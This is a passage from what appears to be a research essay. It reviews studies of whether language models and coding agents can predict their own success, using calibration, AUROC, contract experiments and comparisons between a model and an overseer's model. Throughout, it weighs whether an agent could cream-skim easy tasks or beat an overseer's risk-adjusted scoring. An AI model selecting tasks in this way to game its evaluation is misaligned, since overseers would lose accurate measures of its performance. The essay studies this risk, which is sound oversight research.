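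P(IK) also responded to information supplied with the question. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers added an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Hints for solving maths problems also raised P(IK), though misleading hints partly fooled the model. An agent that makes forecasts this way could account for the documents or code supplied with a task.

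P(IK) probably reflects, in part, how hard a question is for any model, since a comparison of two models found only a small part that was specific to each. The researchers also trained the value head and read its output themselves. An overseer who does the same has the agent's forecast, so a better P(IK) needn't widen the knowledge gap. It does so only if the agent can make a similar forecast for itself and the overseer can't see it.

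### When rising accuracy looks like self-knowledge

Later studies mostly have models state their confidence as a percentage, which works with any model that produces text. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered school science questions and questions built around common misconceptions. The models gave a confidence with every answer, so this measure is closer to P(True) than to P(IK).

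Among the Qwen models, calibration improved with size, as in the 2022 results, because accuracy rose while confidence hardly changed. Calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins) fell on the science questions from 0.497 for the smallest model to 0.023 for the largest. The smallest was right 34% of the time and the largest 92%, while the median confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. The improvement therefore doesn't show that larger models are better at judging what they know.

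Discrimination in Shen's models was weak and improved unevenly with size. On the science questions, AUROC rose from 0.522 to 0.655 for the Qwen models but barely changed for the Llama models, from 0.531 at 1 billion parameters to 0.538 at 8 billion. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model got 89% of the science questions right, but its AUROC was 0.509 on those questions and 0.640 on the misconceptions. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) likewise finds that larger models often, but not always, discriminate better between true and false statements, and that AUROC can be close to chance even when calibration error is low.

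Shen also proves that recalibration cannot make confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones if it keeps the answers in the same order. For the smallest Gemma model, such a correction cut calibration error on the science questions from 0.687 to 0.030 but left AUROC at 0.516. The corrected scores closely match how often the model fails overall, but they barely help identify which questions it gets wrong.

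I don't think constant confidence explains away the 2022 results, however.

If models always reported the same confidence, calibration error would be lower on tasks where accuracy is higher, but Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable relation between accuracy and calibration error across their multiple-choice tasks. A fixed confidence also can't produce an AUROC of 0.864. Still, lower calibration error in newer or larger models doesn't prove growing self-knowledge, because a fixed confidence could also produce it as accuracy rises.

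### Training on correct answers

Kadavath and colleagues looked only briefly at models further trained on human feedback. These models seemed badly calibrated, but making all their probabilities less extreme by the same rule largely fixed this on three tests. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, might damage calibration in ways that no such adjustment could repair.

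Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, using a common form of outcome-based training. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted each maths problem eight times, and training made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's average confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to its own words, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied much less between responses.

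The researchers attribute this to the reward. A model gets the highest reward when it puts all its probability on one correct response, and remaining uncertain on problems it often gets wrong does not increase the reward. Training therefore pushes its probabilities towards the extremes, and this effect carries over to new problems.

The table gives averages over five sets of maths problems. "Overconfidence" is a version of calibration error that counts only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy.

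| | Word probabilities, before | Word probabilities, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| Calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfidence | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the training makes calibration worse, but this depends on the measure. Ordinary calibration error fell, because accuracy rose by about 11 points. Overconfidence rose when the researchers used word probabilities and fell when they used stated confidence. In maths, the model's ability to tell its successes from its failures declined more consistently. AUROC fell on both measures, and stated confidence ended up close to useless. But outcome-based training doesn't always have this effect. In a separate experiment on code, AUROC rose on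 all three test sets, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788.

Developers can also prevent the loss. Ma and colleagues gave the model a separate reward for its stated confidence, based partly on whether the answer was right and partly on the share of its eight attempts that were right. The 2022 value head learned to predict essentially the same share. On the 2024 competition problems, AUROC reached 0.914, compared with 0.556 for stated confidence after ordinary training, and accuracy was about the same. The competition has only 30 problems, so these figures are imprecise, but AUROC was also much higher on the other sets where the comparison is clearest, including a set of 500 more varied problems (0.861 compared with 0.475). The model stated its confidence after working through each problem, so it would need similar training on questions it hasn't yet worked through before it could use this skill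 to choose tasks.

### Frontier models in 2026

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation in every family. More reasoning mostly helped as well, with GPT-5 scoring 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent in the test, came last with 0.367, and five of the fifteen models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have got by guessing at random and stating 25%.

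A Brier score also improves when a model answers more questions correctly, so this trend with size has the same problem as the trend in calibration error. We can partly correct for accuracy by comparing a model's score with that of a constant forecast. A model that is right a fraction a of the time and always states a as its confidence has a Brier score of a(1 − a). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so a constant forecast would score 0.143. Its actual score was lower, at 0.103, so its confidence carried information about individual questions. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105, against 0.208 for a constant forecast. By this measure, the volunteer's confidence was more informative than Gemini's.

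But some of that information doesn't widen the gap between agent and overseer. A quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day, and an overseer can tell as easily as an agent that any answer would be a guess.

Calibration also varies widely between tests. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from subject experts, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% correctly, with a calibration error of 46 percentage points. When the test came out, models typically had accuracy below 10% and errors above 80 points. The leading model now answers 54.8% correctly with an error of 39 points, and the runner-up answers 46.5% correctly with an error of 20 points.

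Much of this improvement, but not all of it, could again come from accuracy rising while confidence stayed high. A model's calibration error on this test cannot be smaller than the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy. The runner-up's average confidence was therefore at most about 67%, and a model further down, with 20% accuracy and an error of 34, averaged at most about 54%. These models clearly had lower average confidence than Shen's small ones. The test's creators also accepted only questions that several leading models of the time had failed. Even a well-calibrated model looks overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong, so the test exaggerates overconfidence in the older models.

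Some changes between models affect only how willing they are to answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and had a slightly lower net score. Mythos 5.1 seems to have a lower confidence threshold for answering, with little change in how well it can tell what it knows.

All these results concern confidence in an answer the model has already produced. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) also measured advance confidence, an agent's stated probability of success before it starts the task. Kale gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 trivia questions, maths problems and logic puzzles, and told them to estimate their chance of success without trying to solve anything. The models then answered, looked at their answers and gave a second estimate. The table gives the AUROC of both estimates.

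| | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before | Claude Sonnet 4.6, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Maths | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

The margins of error are about 0.05 in most cases and 0.09 for Claude in maths, so many of the differences between the two estimates could be due to chance. The clear exception is Claude in maths, where its estimates before attempting a problem did not predict whether it would solve it, but its estimates afterwards predicted fairly well whether it had. An agent like this would be poor at choosing which maths problems to attempt but good at deciding which finished solutions to hand in.

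Good calibration and good discrimination often didn't go together. Claude's forecasts before answering trivia questions had a calibration error of only 0.071, but their AUROC was 0.656. GPT-5.4 was badly overconfident about maths, with a calibration error of 0.381, but its AUROC was higher, at 0.719. GPT-5.4's maths forecasts would therefore be more useful for picking tasks than Claude's trivia forecasts, despite their worse calibration.

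Both models had a lower AUROC on trivia than the 0.864 that Anthropic's far weaker model reached in 2022. This doesn't mean that self-knowledge has declined, because the 2022 model had trained on its own results for thousands of similar questions, while Kale's models were only told to reflect. The 2022 scoring also removed most of the luck, and the trivia questions that a 2026 model still gets wrong are probably harder to spot in advance. But the comparison suggests that a model can become much more capable without becoming good at predicting its own success, and that training on its own record may matter more than size.

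## Agents asked to predict success before starting work

The advance forecasts discussed so far, such as P(IK), were mostly about single questions. Barkan and colleagues asked agents to predict their success at coding work in three experiments, which covered single exercises, a series of paid contracts and long software repairs.

The single exercises came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that each ask for a Python function. The researchers showed a model each task, told it not to solve the task yet, and asked how likely it was to succeed in one attempt. The prompt warned that failing later would be a very serious mistake. The researchers then had the model attempt the task separately. They repeated this with models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, and ranked the models within each family by average score on four tests of coding and general knowledge.

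Every model predicted that it would solve more tasks than it did. This overconfidence shrank with every step up in capability in the Claude family but showed no trend in the Llama and GPT families. Discrimination, the ability to rank tasks by how likely the model is to solve them, matters more for choosing tasks. Most models ranked tasks better than chance, but discrimination, measured by AUROC, improved with capability only in the Claude family. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, so the improvement may partly have been catching up.

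### Nine contracts in a row

The second experiment was the series of coding contracts mentioned earlier, with nine offers in a row, a dollar won or lost on each one accepted, and half of the tasks within the model's ability. Let A be the share of solvable tasks that a model accepts, and B the share of unsolvable ones. Its average profit per contract offered is then

A/2 − B/2 = (A − B)/2.

A model with perfect self-knowledge accepts every solvable task and no others, so A is 1, B is 0, and it earns $0.50 per contract. A model that accepts everything loses a dollar as often as it wins one, so it earns nothing on average. Refusing everything also earns nothing.

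To get tasks with known outcomes, the researchers took 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They ran each model once on each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts, filling the places with random tasks from the two groups. GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so the researchers replaced the tasks on which those two had different results. This makes the comparison between models fair, because differences in profit come almost entirely from judgement rather than coding ability. But the same tasks were therefore easy or hard for nearly every model. An overseer who had run any other model on them would have known which contracts would succeed, so the experiment can't show whether an agent knows something that an overseer could not find out.

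The models varied a lot in what they learned from their results. GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its forecasts and kept accepting nearly every contract, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose even though its AUROC did not improve. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, with only slight gains in AUROC, while several smaller models got worse at telling good contracts from bad. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, although Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time, even though they could do only half the tasks they had seen.

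A better cut-off can raise profits even if the forecasts stay the same. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of success to 60% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones, and a 70% chance to all the rest. Its AUROC is 0.60. If it accepts anything above 50%, it accepts every contract and earns nothing. If it accepts only the tasks it rates at 90%, it earns (0.6 − 0.4)/2 = $0.10 per contract.

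GPT-4.1 was in much the same position. In an earlier forum post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut calculated what models would earn under two rules for accepting contracts. Under the direct rule, a model accepts any contract it forecasts more than a 50% chance of completing, which is the break-even point when a win and a loss are worth the same. The recalibrated rule instead uses whichever cut-off would have earned the most given the model's actual results. GPT-4.1 accepts every contract under the direct rule and earns nothing. Under the recalibrated rule it earns about $0.10 per contract, a fifth of what it would earn if it knew in advance which contracts it would complete.

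That figure also gives a rough idea of the model's AUROC, which is the area under the curve that plots A against B as the cut-off falls. A profit of $0.10 means that A exceeds B by about 0.2 at the best cut-off, so the curve never rises more than about 0.2 above the diagonal. The area under it is therefore at most about 0.68, and at least about 0.60 if the curve bends smoothly up to that height. GPT-4.1 was only slightly better than chance at ranking coding tasks.

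The recalibrated rule beat chance only when a moderate share of the contracts was solvable. For example, if the invented model above can do 80% of the tasks, it earns $0.60 per contract by accepting everything but only $0.40 by accepting just those it rates at 90%, because it turns down too much profitable work. An agent judged by its success rate would still benefit from taking only the tasks it rates at 90%, which raises that rate from 80% to 86%. Weak discrimination can therefore help an agent cream-skim even when it doesn't help it earn more on fixed-price contracts.

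Barkan and colleagues attribute part of the drop in acceptances to risk aversion. Each model's decisions fitted a cut-off in its estimated chance of success quite closely, and they used the cut-offs to work out how much the model seemed to value each dollar. Suppose the cut-off for a model with no profit so far is 80%. Accepting and declining are worth the same at the cut-off, so if gaining a dollar is worth 1 and losing a dollar is worth −x, then 0.8 − 0.2x = 0 and x is 4. Losing a dollar therefore counts four times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse at every level of profit.

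But a model that discounts its own forecasts would behave the same way. If its 80% forecasts have come true only half the time, refusing a contract it rates at 75% is sensible even without any aversion to risk. The prompt also encouraged this by telling models that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence and that they should be more judicious in future. The difference matters because some remedies, such as the random pay schemes that Ederer and colleagues studied, discourage gaming only by risk-averse agents.

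In these two experiments the researchers switched off hidden reasoning, the private working that many models do before they reply. This stopped a model from solving the whole exercise before it stated its confidence, but real agents can usually think before they accept a task. In Kale's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could judge its success at maths only after attempting the problems, so on short tasks an agent with time to think could probably choose much better than these results suggest. The researchers also note that they had no human programmers to compare with, and that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever actually guides its decisions, although the two matched well here.

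### Forecasts during longer work

The third experiment avoided the problem with reasoning by using tasks too long to solve in private. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects, which an agent fixes by reading files, editing code and running commands. Barkan and colleagues used 499 of them, allowed up to 70 tool calls (single commands or actions) per problem, and asked for a new forecast after every call. They tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models, including two from each company with reasoning switched on. The first forecast only closely approximates advance confidence, because it came after the first tool call.

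Most models' forecasts did not improve as the agents got to know each problem, although the researchers had expected them to. All ten models were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more so as it worked. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, was the only one whose overconfidence fell substantially. Only four of the ten had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than after the first call. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below where it had started, because they quickly became confident about problems they went on to solve and then slowly became confident about the others too. Models with reasoning were no better than those without it, and models that solved more problems were generally no better at distinguishing the problems they solved from those they didn't.

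*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder work, using 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix touches about four files. One copy of a model attempted each problem, and another predicted whether the first would succeed. Before the work began, the predicting copy could read the whole code repository but not run or change anything. This tests what an agent could find out about a job more fairly than asking it to judge the description alone.

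| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| AUROC before work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC a quarter of the way through | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| AUROC three quarters of the way through | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| AUROC after reviewing the finished fix | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after reviewing it for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

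The forecasts were far too high, but GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude seemed somewhat able to predict which problems they would solve. Gemini gave nearly every problem close to a 100% chance of success, so its forecasts could do almost nothing to rank them. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the margins of error are large. For forecasts made before starting work, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude, so neither result clearly rules out chance.

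All three models had a slightly higher AUROC when predicting success before the work than when judging the finished fix. None of the differences is statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues plausibly suggest that a tidy-looking fix reassures the reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the forecaster estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent might not know the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing neat code, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the code failed.

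Doubts that grew during the work were also mostly uninformative. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. The forecast fell almost as much on attempts that failed as on attempts that succeeded, so an agent that quit tasks because of such doubts would abandon good attempts along with bad ones.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs improved calibration for every model, but for different reasons. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered forecasts by about the same amount on failures (12 points) and successes (11 points), so the forecasts became no better at distinguishing the two. A simple statistical correction to the original forecasts improved calibration far more. For Claude, it lowered forecasts by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, which suggests the reviewer noticed real faults, though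 this difference could also be due to chance.

### Accuracy and self-knowledge on terminal tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) tested how well models predict their own success on terminal tasks, in which an agent configures systems, repairs software or processes data by typing commands. It compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, with two 9-billion-parameter models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model read only the task description and gave its probability of success as a single number. The researchers averaged five forecasts per task and compared the average with the results of up to 32 attempts. The comparison seems at first to show a clear advantage for GLM-5.2, the more capable model.

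On the 100 TBLite tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. GLM-5.2's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.30 and 0.40 for the small models. Suvarna and colleagues correctly conclude that small models are less calibrated about their own chances of success, but this doesn't show that they are worse at predicting which tasks they can do.

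Adding the overestimates to the success rates gives average forecasts of about 86% for GLM-5.2, 77% for Tmax-9B and 80% for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen's average forecast was only 6 points lower than GLM's, but its success rate was 31 points lower. Most of the difference in their overconfidence therefore comes from GLM succeeding more often. Because GLM succeeded 73% of the time, it could have overestimated its success rate by at most 27 points, compared with Qwen's 38.

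The Brier scores can be split in a similar way, into three terms. The first is again a(1 − a), the score of a constant forecast at the true success rate a. The second is the square of the average error, which is added when forecasts are too high or too low on average. The third is the variance of the forecasts minus twice their covariance with the outcomes. It is the effect of varying the forecasts from task to task, and it is negative if that variation improved the score and positive if it made the score worse.

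| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 72.8% | 55.1% | 42.0% |
| Score of a constant forecast at the true rate | 0.198 | 0.247 | 0.244 |
| Added by the average overestimate | 0.017 | 0.048 | 0.144 |
| Remainder | −0.005 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

GLM's Brier score was better than Qwen's by 0.19. About 0.13 of that comes from GLM overestimating its success rate by less, and 0.05 from its success rate being further from 50%. That leaves only 0.02 for how the forecasts varied across tasks. In GLM's 0.09 lead over Tmax, this remainder is 0.01. The published figures are rounded, so each remainder could be off by nearly 0.01. All three models would have had better Brier scores if they had stated their true success rate every time.

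But a remainder near zero doesn't prove that a model can't rank tasks, because the model could put them in a useful order and still spoil its score by exaggerating the differences between them. AUROC would settle the question, but the researchers measured only overconfidence and the Brier score. The comparison therefore supports the claim that GLM's probabilities are more accurate, but gives almost no evidence about whether GLM would be better at picking easy tasks.

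Results on a harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, suggest that the small models could detect differences in difficulty. Tmax's success rate was about 24 points lower there than on TBLite, and its average forecast was about 22 points lower. Qwen's success rate fell by 20 points and its forecast by about 17, while GLM's fell by roughly 10 and 8. The 9-billion-parameter models adjusted their forecasts about as fully as the large one. But an overseer also knows which benchmark a task comes from, so this ability wouldn't help an agent beat a risk-adjusted score.

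Capability made a clearer difference when models judged finished work. For each TBLite task, Suvarna and colleagues gave every model the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and had it choose the one most likely to have succeeded. A random choice would succeed 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would reach 85%. GLM-5.2 chose a successful attempt 64.6% of the time, compared with 55.4% for Tmax and 54.2% for Qwen itself. Because the attempts were the same, GLM's greater skill at the tasks can't have made judging easier by changing the mix of successes and failures. A capable agent that is allowed many attempts therefore has an advantage in choosing which one to submit, even if it is no better at predicting which tasks it will complete.

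### Choosing unsolved problems

In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies curved spaces with differential equations (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). They told it to include only those it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on all of them for about three weeks, with web access, computing tools and several copies of itself running in parallel. The researchers removed 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, which left 87.

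The model solved nine of the 87 problems, or 10.3%, with proofs checked by computer. It had forecast an average 61.7% chance of success, which would have meant about 54 solutions. The nine solutions are remarkable mathematics, but the model had picked all 87 problems because it expected to solve most of them. Its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% for every problem.

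Its ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved six of the 26 problems it had rated at 70% or more and three of the 61 it had rated lower. Its success rate on the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more was 3.3 times its rate on the rest. So although the model badly misjudged its overall chances, it could have more than doubled its success rate by working only on the problems it rated highest.

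This is the highest AUROC for a frontier agent in these studies, but with only nine successes, a rough calculation puts the 95% margin of error at about 0.2 either way. The successes also weren't independent, since one argument solved two linked problems and another solved three. Khaitan and colleagues did not fix the amount of work per problem, so the ranking could have been partly self-fulfilling if the model worked harder on problems that looked promising. The model was never asked to attempt the conjectures it left off the list, so we can't tell how much the original selection helped.

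### Training an agent to predict failure

The agents discussed so far relied on the self-knowledge their ordinary training had given them. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara tried to teach an agent self-knowledge directly. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, an older and fairly weak model, and the main test was ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household chores by typing actions. With each action, the agent stated a probability that the whole episode would end in success. It succeeded in about 20% of its attempts.

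Before training, the agent's first forecast carried almost no signal, with an AUROC of 0.562. Even this seems to have been mostly noise. When Hathidara removed the randomness from the model's output in a separate check, the first forecast was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks. The agent could tell tasks apart quite well once the game had responded to its first actions. Averaging its forecasts over the first three steps of all attempts at a task gave a ranking with an AUROC of 0.825.

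Hathidara trained the agent on its own results. The agent attempted each task six times and earned one reward for success and another for the accuracy of its forecasts, based on the Brier score. When all six attempts at a task failed, training lowered the agent's confidence at every step, including the first. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, and the AUROC of the first forecast rose to between 0.642 and 0.700. Across the first three steps, the most confident tenth of forecasts came from attempts that succeeded 56% to 66% of the time, up from 49%. The overall success rate stayed at about 20%.

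In ALFWorld, the agent learned which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, the first forecast was no better than chance at picking the ones that would succeed, and training did not clearly change that. This is exactly the kind of knowledge that cream-skimming needs, because an agent choosing tasks has to compare tasks and not its attempts at one of them. (In a second text game, training did seem to improve early forecasts within tasks, but Hathidara could not rule out that this came from the agent stating its confidence more reliably.)

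The study also shows that forecasts made during the work can easily mislead. Failed episodes in ALFWorld last longer than successful ones, so a rule that used only the step number, scoring later steps lower, reached an AUROC of 0.817 across all steps, compared with 0.740 for the untrained agent's confidence. The rule cannot distinguish between attempts at the first step, because they all have the same step number.

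Calibration error across all steps also fell, from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. But much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average stated confidence fell from about 48% to between 8% and 16%, a correction an agent could make without learning anything about individual tasks.

### Do more capable agents rank their tasks better?

There is some evidence that more capable agents predict their own success better, but no general trend. On BigCodeBench, only the Claude family showed this improvement. In Hathidara's study, the 14-billion-parameter version of a model succeeded almost twice as often before training as the 7-billion-parameter version (36.9% against 20.1%). Yet its first forecasts were only slightly better (AUROC 0.599 against 0.562), and its ranking of tasks over the first three steps was practically the same (0.830 against 0.825). Two model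 sizes are too few for a trend, but they show that a model can become much more capable without ranking tasks much more accurately.

Two broader studies suggest the same. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports no detectable effect of capability on self-knowledge across models, though its results from models' self-reports don't rule out a trend that a larger sample might reveal. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-4B was better calibrated than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B and better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But it was worse at ranking whole tasks by how accurate it would be on them, a skill an agent would need to choose among kinds of work.

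Capability could still have an effect that these tests miss, because models may have more information about their chances of success than their percentage estimates reflect. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models' ratings of how much effort a task took predicted their success better than their confidence ratings did. Overconfidence also shrank with model size on standard tasks but remained large on hard ones. An agent learning to choose easy tasks could use any cue that worked, including its sense of effort, without having to put it into words.

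Comparing AUROC across models is also difficult because luck limits how high it can go. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 42% of its attempts on TBLite but solved 85% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts, so it solved many tasks only some of the time. Even a perfect forecaster couldn't predict which attempts at those tasks would succeed. If a stronger model is more consistent, its AUROC may rise even if it judges difficulty no better. AUROC can also fall without any decline in judgement when a model solves nearly everything, because the few remaining failures may have causes that can't be seen in the task description.

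Current agents seem able to rank their tasks somewhat better than chance before starting, but this ability does not seem to have reliably kept pace with their ability to do the work. This gives overseers little protection. Before training, one weak 7-billion-parameter agent gave nearly the same first forecast for every task. Training it on its own record raised the forecast's AUROC to as much as 0.70, a far bigger change than doubling the model's size made.

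## Does a model know its own failures better than another model does?

An agent that can rank its tasks can beat a risk-adjusted score only if the overseer cannot produce the same ranking. The overseer will usually have its own model to make forecasts with, so the most direct test is to compare a model's forecast of its own success with another model's forecast of it.

An early test of this kind, part of Anthropic's 2022 experiments, used two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training text. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality collection, and model B on one pass through that collection plus a larger, lower-quality collection of web pages. Each model was then trained to predict its own success on trivia questions. The test included 650 questions that only A got right and 826 that only B got right. A's average estimate of its chance of success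 was 46.3% on the questions only it got right and 40.8% on those only B got right. B's averages were 47.7% on its own questions and 40.9% on A's. Each model was therefore about six percentage points more confident on the questions that it alone got right, which suggests that at least part of its forecast was specific to itself.

Each model was forecasting its own success, but an overseer needs to forecast the agent's, so the researchers also trained each model on the other's record. The table gives the AUROC of the resulting forecasts.

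| | Forecasting A's success | Forecasting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Model A as forecaster | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Model B as forecaster | 0.863 | 0.872 |

B forecast A's success as well as A did, but B forecast its own success better than A did. Either comparison alone can mislead, because one model may be the better forecaster overall. Averaging over the whole table avoids this, since each model forecasts once for itself and once for the other. The average AUROC was 0.868 when models forecast their own success and 0.855 when they forecast the other's, a small own-model advantage of 0.013. The Brier score was also slightly better when models forecast their own success, by about 0.007.

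### Larger models trained on the same records

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The researchers then used about 10,000 past results to train models to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly, and tested them on about 3,500 new questions. The predicting model was given only the question in one version, as an agent would be when choosing its tasks, and both the question and the answer in the other.

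They conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness. In their main example, Llama3-70B predicted its own results correctly 77.6% of the time from the question alone, while Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's results correctly 78.2% of the time. This is weak evidence, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well as either model.

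AUROC is more informative because a constant forecast scores only 0.5. The table shows averages of the published AUROC figures for pairs of models, calculated as before.

| Pair of models | What the forecaster saw | Forecasting itself | Forecasting the other | Own-model advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Question | 0.738 | 0.733 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Question | 0.729 | 0.720 | +0.009 |
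| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question | 0.755 | 0.743 | +0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Question and answer | 0.783 | 0.797 | −0.014 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question and answer | 0.813 | 0.830 | −0.017 |

When forecasters saw only the question, the own-model advantage was positive in all three pairs, and for the largest models it was about the same as in 2022. However, Xiao and colleagues report two separate AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B forecasting its own performance, 0.719 and 0.730. If repeating the same training can change the AUROC by 0.011, none of these advantages is clearly real.

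When the forecaster could see the answer, the advantage reversed. Qwen2.5-72B reached an AUROC of 0.875 when judging Llama's answers, while Llama reached 0.788 when judging its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers. That explains why Qwen was the better judge, but it shouldn't make both models worse on average at judging themselves. The reversal more likely happened because a model tends to accept its own mistakes as correct. So an agent may have a slight advantage in choosing questions, but an overseer with a comparable model may be better at telling which finished answers are wrong.

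In another test, the researchers compared five smaller models that had no training in forecasting. The models predicted their own results with an average AUROC of 0.685 and each other's with an average of 0.694. Qwen3-8B was the best forecaster of all five models' results, including its own, but it forecast the other four models' results better than its own.

Most of these comparisons used models of about the same size, but an overseer may have to judge an agent more capable than any model it can use. The closest test of this used three Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, which could see the answers they were judging. The largest model correctly judged 83.1% of the smallest model's answers, while the smallest correctly judged only 68.7% of its own. The largest model correctly judged 82.5% of its own answers. The smallest correctly judged 79.4% of them, barely more than the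 roughly 78.8% it would have scored by calling every answer correct.

A small model can judge answers much better if it has been trained on results from more models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the results of eight different models. It judged Llama3-70B's answers with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.788 for Llama trained on its own results. It also reached 0.877 on answers from Qwen3-32B, a larger model whose results it had never seen, slightly better than Qwen3-32B's own 0.861 without special training. An overseer with results from many systems can thus partly make up for having a weaker model. But in both cases the small model read finished answers, which an overseer doesn't have when an agent is deciding what to attempt.

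### How agreement between models hides private knowledge

Two forecasters with equal scores may have different information, as in the earlier coding example. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus* that this is especially likely when models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In their tests, pairs of models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. If an outside model can predict that it will answer a question correctly, it can usually predict that the other model will too. Its forecast may then look as good as the other model's own, even though it has no specific information about that model.

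Suppose an agent and an outside model each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 40, both are wrong on 40, and each is right alone on 10. The outside model can predict its own results perfectly, and it predicts that the agent's will be the same. It is therefore correct about the agent on the 80 questions where their results match. The agent correctly predicts its own results on 68 of those 80 questions and 12 of the other 20. That is also 80 in total, so the comparison shows no advantage for the agent.

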